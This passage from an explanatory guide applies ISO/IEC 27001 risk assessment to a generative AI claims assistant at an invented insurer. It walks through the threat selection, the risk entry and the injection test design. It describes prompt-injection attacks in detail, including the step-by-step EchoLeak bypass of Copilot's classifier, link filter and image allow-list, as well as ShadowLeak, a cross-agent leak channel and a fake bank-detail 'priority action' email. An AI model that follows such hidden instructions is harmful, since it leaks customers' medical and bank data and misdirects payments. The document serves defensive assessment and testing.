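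This is a good reason to value the certificate as evidence of how a vendor works. The certificate gives the firm reason to trust that someone will act on a reported weakness, but the firm still needs a test report to learn how weak the current version is. The argument also depends on auditors knowing enough about AI to notice what is missing. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. An ISMS auditor who examines the assistant needs similar knowledge.

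#### How an auditor can use ISO/IEC 27090

The auditor can use ISO/IEC 27090 for this, but only as a source of questions. The standard is guidance, so an auditor can't report a nonconformity merely because a vendor ignored it, and a supplier has no basis for advertising itself as "certified to ISO/IEC 27090".

An auditor might pick prompt injection from the guidance and ask how the vendor assessed it for the assistant. A low rating may be sound, for example if the assistant reads only text written by the vendor's own staff. If nobody considered the threat even though the assistant reads outside email, the auditor can report a finding against clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001, which requires the vendor to identify its information security risks. If the vendor's risk assessors had never heard of prompt injection, the auditor may report a second finding under the requirement for competent staff.

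## A worked example: a customer-service assistant

The insurer in this example is invented, as are all figures about it, its risks and its tests. It sells motor and household policies and already runs an ISMS. Its claims staff use an assistant that runs on a hosted language model. When a claims handler opens a case, the assistant reads new mail from the customer, a garage or a doctor, searches the claims documents and shows a summary in a browser panel. It also sends routine replies by itself, such as confirmations that an invoice has arrived.

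A customer-service assistant is a typical use of generative AI. A 2025 survey by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, found that 65 per cent of insurers already used generative AI, mostly in customer service, claims and back-office work, according to Mondaq's *Where AI Can Quietly Distort Captive Decision-Making*.

### The asset list

The OWASP AI Exchange suggests following data, instructions and actions through the system, listing the assets at each step, and assigning each one to an owner or supplier.

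| Asset | Why it matters | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail and attachments | Anyone can write them, and the model reads them | Head of claims |
| Claims documents | Contain medical reports and bank details | Head of claims |
| Search index | Covers the documents of all customers | IT operations |
| System prompt | Sets what the assistant should and shouldn't do | IT operations |
| Email tool and its credentials | Can send text to any address | IT operations |
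| Browser panel | Displays whatever the model writes, including links and images | IT operations |
| Logs of prompts and answers | Hold copies of medical data | IT operations and supplier |
| Model | Determines how the assistant reacts to a hidden instruction | Supplier |
| Function: a reply discloses only data from the open claim | Customers rely on it | Head of claims |

The function in the last row is the business asset, and the others support it. The browser panel is easy to leave out because it stores nothing.

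For systems that retrieve documents, the Exchange adds questions about the index, including whether anyone other than trusted engineers can influence its contents and whether the search respects the access rights on the original documents. At the insurer, every customer, garage and doctor can influence the index, because their letters go into the claims files. The search does not respect access rights, because a handler may open only the claims of one region, but the assistant searches with a service account that can read all claims.

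### Selecting the threats

The Exchange's questions then reduce its catalogue to the threats that apply.

| Question | Insurer's answer | Consequence for the threat list |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Yes | Indirect prompt injection stays; direct injection matters only for staff, because nobody else can type prompts |
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | The supplier | Poisoning of the insurer's own training data, leaks of that data and model theft drop out; a poisoned model from the supplier stays |
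| Who runs the model? | The supplier | Tampering with the running model becomes a matter for the contract |
| Does the system insert data into the model's input? | Yes: mail, claims documents, system prompt | Manipulation of this data and leaks from the index stay |
| Does the model classify things? | No | Evasion drops out |
| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes, it sends email | The impact of an injection rises |
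| Can it send data to an attacker, and can it reach sensitive data? | Yes to both | A data leak through injection stays |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes | Leaks of prompts, for example from the supplier's logs, stay |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes | Harmful code or links in the output stay |

Excessive use that makes the service slow or expensive stays on every list, whatever the answers.

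Some of the excluded threats can become relevant again. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on old claims, it has training data to protect. If it asks the assistant to mark suspicious claims, a fraudster has a reason to try evasion.

Membership inference no longer applies to training data once the insurer's training data is out of scope, but the Exchange advises treating inserted documents as if they were training data. The insurer therefore has to check whether an outsider could learn from the assistant's replies that a particular person has a claim on file, which may itself be sensitive if the claim concerns an injury.

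The most serious threat is data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together make it possible, and the insurer's assistant meets all of them: it reads outsiders' text, can reach sensitive data and can send data out. Limiting its replies to the sender's address wouldn't help, because the sender may be the attacker.

### The risk entry

The insurer multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. It uses the engineering firm's likelihood scale, on which 2 means once in 10 to 100 years and 3 means once in 1 to 10 years. An impact of 3 means that one customer's documents reach an outsider, and an impact of 4 means that the documents of up to 1,000 customers do.

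| Field | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Scenario | CS-07: an email with hidden instructions makes the assistant send other customers' documents to an outsider |
| Attacker and motive | Fraud gang that wants bank details and medical reports for extortion and false claims |
| Access and knowledge | Holds a cheap policy with one open claim; knows that an assistant reads the mail; sees only its replies |
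| Resources | Two people for two weeks; about 30 emails before staff become suspicious |
| Likelihood | 0.5 campaigns a year × 90% reach the assistant × 10% succeed = 0.045 a year, or once in 22 years: 2 |
| Impact | Documents of several hundred customers before anyone notices: 4 |
| Risk level | 8, with a range of 4 to 12 |
| Acceptance threshold | The insurer treats any risk above 9 |
| Owner | Head of claims, who has the authority to switch the assistant off |
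| Decision | No release until a test has checked the 10% |

The Exchange lists factors for judging likelihood, including the attacker's motive, access and risk of getting caught. All three make an attack more likely here. Anyone can write to the claims address, and a gang can use throwaway accounts to hide its identity.

The number of campaigns is harder to estimate. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign in October. Its messages contained a conventional lure for the reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Barracuda sells protection against such mail, and it didn't say how widespread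 the campaign was. These reports show that attempts happen but not how often, so "one campaign every two years" is still the assessors' guess.

The 10 per cent is based on the supplier's report that 0.3 per cent of injections succeed on a public benchmark. Over 30 independent emails, that gives about a 9 per cent chance of at least one success, which the assessors rounded up. Such a figure may be unreliable, because a model's resistance to injection can vary widely between sets of attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks on a simulated email assistant from 839 competition participants. A model trained specifically to resist injection let through fewer than 5 per cent of attacks on earlier benchmarks, but 32 per cent of attacks from this competition. The assessors therefore allow for a campaign success rate of 2 to 60 per cent, which puts the risk level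 between 4 and 12, a range that spans the threshold.

### One test, derived from the entry

The likelihood rises from 2 to 3 when a leak becomes more frequent than once in ten years, or 0.1 a year. About 0.45 campaigns a year reach the assistant, so the critical success rate is

0.1 / 0.45 ≈ 22 per cent.

The test has to determine whether the true rate is above or below 22 per cent. If no campaign succeeds, at least 12 campaigns are needed to bring the 95 per cent upper bound below that value, and 12 would put it just below. The attempt budget is therefore 12 campaigns of 30 emails, 360 emails in all, with a different tester planning each campaign.

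The testers work on a copy of the system with 200 fictitious customers. Each customer's file contains a unique account number and a unique phrase in a medical report. An attempt succeeds if a mailbox or server outside the test system receives data about any customer other than the one whose claim is open. A program searches all outgoing data for these numbers and phrases. A tester also reads the outgoing text, because the assistant might describe a diagnosis in other words.

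The position of the hidden instruction also matters. In an evaluation described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan used only places that an arbitrary attacker could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. At the insurer, the body of an email and an attached repair estimate meet both conditions. The policy number field holds only ten characters, so it doesn't qualify.

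Gray Swan used an automated attacker it had trained against Claude models, so the report urges caution in comparing models. If the insurer uses such a tool on an assistant that runs on a model other than Claude, a low success rate may only mean that the tool was trained to attack Claude. The insurer therefore has people write the emails for at least some campaigns.

Those emails should ask for something that resembles ordinary claims work. Dziemian and colleagues designed the harmful actions in their competition to fit the agent's current task. An injection also doesn't have to look technical. One email that worked in LLMail-Inject was a chatty note from a supposed colleague, who promised pizza and beer in return for sending a confirmation.

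The testers record how far each email gets. In LLMail-Inject, an attack counted only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the model called the email tool with the right content. About 29,000 distinct prompts triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also evaded the defences. A tester who counted every prompt that triggered the tool would have reported roughly ten times as many successes.

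### The result and the new rating

In the results, which are also invented, the supplier's filter stops 41 of the 360 emails and the assistant reads the other 319. In 37 cases it searches for other customers' documents, and in 9 of those it sends some of the data out. The 9 successful emails come from 5 campaigns.

The success rate per email is 2.5 per cent. This is about eight times the supplier's figure but well within the range that Dziemian and colleagues measured. The rate that matters for the entry is 5 out of 12 campaigns, or 42 per cent:

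0.5 × 0.9 × 0.42 ≈ 0.19 leaks a year, or about once in five years.

The likelihood is now 3 and the risk level 12, so the insurer has to treat the risk. With only 12 campaigns, the 95 per cent range for the success rate is wide, at about 15 to 72 per cent. The likelihood would still be 2 if the insurer used the lower end of that range, or if it assumed that gangs attack only once in ten years. The head of claims could argue for either assumption, but neither is a good reason to release an assistant that has just sent out medical reports in 5 of 12 campaigns.

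### Controls and the statement of applicability

The obvious response is a better filter. In LLMail-Inject, text classifiers caught only 60 to 68 per cent of the attacks, while a second language model that judged each email caught 99.4 per cent. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to stop 95 per cent of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". He is right if the attacker can keep trying, but the gang in this entry has only about 30 live emails, and Abdelnabi and colleagues found that attackers needed five to six times as many attempts against the judge as against the classifiers. The insurer therefore adds a judge model, but it doesn't lower the rating, because the gang may be able to practise on a similar filter elsewhere.

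The controls that count towards the new rating work outside the model. The search service now returns only documents from the open claim, whatever the model requests. The assistant can send only fixed templates without free text, and a handler must send everything else. The browser panel shows plain text and loads no external content.

The testers then run 12 new campaigns. Several emails still make the assistant request other customers' files, but the search service blocks the requests and no data leaves. The upper bound on the campaign success rate is again 22 per cent, which gives slightly less than one leak every ten years and a likelihood of 2. Since the assistant can reach only one customer's documents at a time, the impact falls to 3. The new risk level is 6, and the head of claims accepts it.

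The statement of applicability gets these lines:

| Control | Reason for inclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 Information access restriction: search limited to the open claim | Treats CS-07 by keeping other customers' documents out of the model's reach | In place; passed second test |
| Own control: automatic email from fixed templates only | Treats CS-07 by removing free text from automatic email | In place; passed second test |
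| Own control: plain text in the browser panel | Treats CS-07 by blocking images and links that could carry data out | In place; passed second test |

The retest trigger in the register reads: "Repeat all 12 campaigns when the supplier changes the model, or when anyone changes the search rights, the templates or the panel. Rerun the nine successful emails every month."

### The same assistant without the email tool

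Suppose the insurer had instead bought a version of the assistant that can't send email, and had introduced none of these controls. According to the Exchange, the threat of indirect prompt injection "remains theoretical" and needs no treatment if the organisation is only concerned about leaks of sensitive data and the system has no way to send data to an attacker. The Exchange gives email as its example of a way to send data, so an assessor could easily close CS-07 at this point.

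The assessor would be wrong, as a later passage in the Exchange shows, because data can still leave in the address of an image that the panel loads or of a link that the handler clicks, as with the engineering firm's assistant.

#### How EchoLeak got data out

This has happened in a real product, though only in research. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The attacker sent one email to an employee and waited for that employee to ask Copilot a question. The attack had to get past several defences:

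1. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions. The email evaded it by addressing its request to the human recipient, as ordinary business mail would. It also asked that the answer not mention the email.
2. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a variant that puts the address at the end of the text.
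3. A link needs a click, so the researchers made Copilot write an image instead, which the employee's program loads automatically.
4. The program loaded images only from approved addresses. One of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web pages on request, and this service passed the data on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real case of its kind, which is true of data theft that requires no click but not of prompt injection in general. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, reported in February 2024. In that case, Copilot hid mailbox data in a link as invisible characters, and the user had to click the link.

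The fourth step is the most instructive for the insurer. A list of approved addresses sets a limit outside the model, but that limit is only as strong as the least secure service on the list. When researchers found a similar flaw in Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, the company chose a simpler remedy and stopped rendering URLs as links.

#### How the rating changes

The table uses the earlier estimates for the number of campaigns and for access, along with two assumptions. The first is that data gets into an image address or link 42 per cent of the time, as often as it got into an email in the first test. The second is that a handler clicks one in five of the links that contain data.

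| Version of the assistant (figures invented) | Leaks a year | Likelihood | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the email tool, before treatment | 0.19 | 3 | 12 |
| No email tool, with the email tool taken as the only way out | None | Not rated | "Theoretical" |
| No email tool, panel loads images | 0.19 | 3 | 12 |
| No email tool, panel shows links but no images | 0.04 | 2 | 8 |
| No email tool, panel shows plain text | No known route | 1 | 4 |

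If the panel loads images, removing the email tool doesn't change the rating. With links only, the level falls below the threshold, but it would return to 12 if the handlers clicked more than about half of the links. The insurer would also have to test the 42 per cent figure, because writing an image address is a different task for the model from filling in an email.

The rating of 1 for plain text depends on whether the supplier's servers make outside requests, which the insurer can't see. They may do so even if the insurer's panel doesn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on a ChatGPT research agent with access to a Gmail account. A hidden instruction made the agent visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. The request came from the provider's side, so the user's browser and the company's own computers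 might have no record of it.

Data can also leave through a part of the service that nobody regards as a connection. Check Point researchers found that ChatGPT agents working for different customers, with no direct internet access, could leave text for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration in which the researchers used this service to move one user's email data into another user's session. OpenAI has since closed this route. The insurer should therefore ask its supplier which outside addresses and shared services the model and its tools can reach, and record the answer as an assumption behind the rating.

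Two competent assessors may still disagree. Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Recording a short reason beside each score at least helps a later assessor see why the scores differ.

The shortcut also applies only if leaks are the organisation's sole concern. Barracuda described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false "priority action" to its summary, asking the employee to change a supplier's bank details. An insurer pays garages every day, and a handler who follows such a summary sends the money to a criminal. This attack works without any data leaving the system, so the risk needs its own entry, and neither removing the email tool nor using the plain-text panel reduces it. The insurer could instead require staff to phone the garage before changing its bank details.

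### Where a conventional assessment would have stopped

A conventional assessor would have done some of this work well. They would have listed the claims database, the mail server and the supplier, and asked about encryption, passwords and certificates. A careful assessor would also have objected to a service account that can read every claim. Restricting the account's access under control 8.3 would have reduced the impact of CS-07 from 4 to 3, even if nobody at the insurer knew about prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral connect the steps of EchoLeak with familiar controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, such as least privilege and restrictions on where information may flow.

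The assessment would have stopped at the mail gateway, where the assessor checks whether the insurer verifies senders, filters spam and scans attachments for malware. The gang's email passes every check because it comes from a real customer with an open claim, has no attachment and consists of a few polite sentences. In a conventional threat model, the message is now harmless text in a claims file, so the assessor has no reason to ask what the model might do after reading it, or why the panel that displays summaries should be blocked from loading images. A penetration tester working from that assessment would attack the login page and the mail server, and could find both secure.
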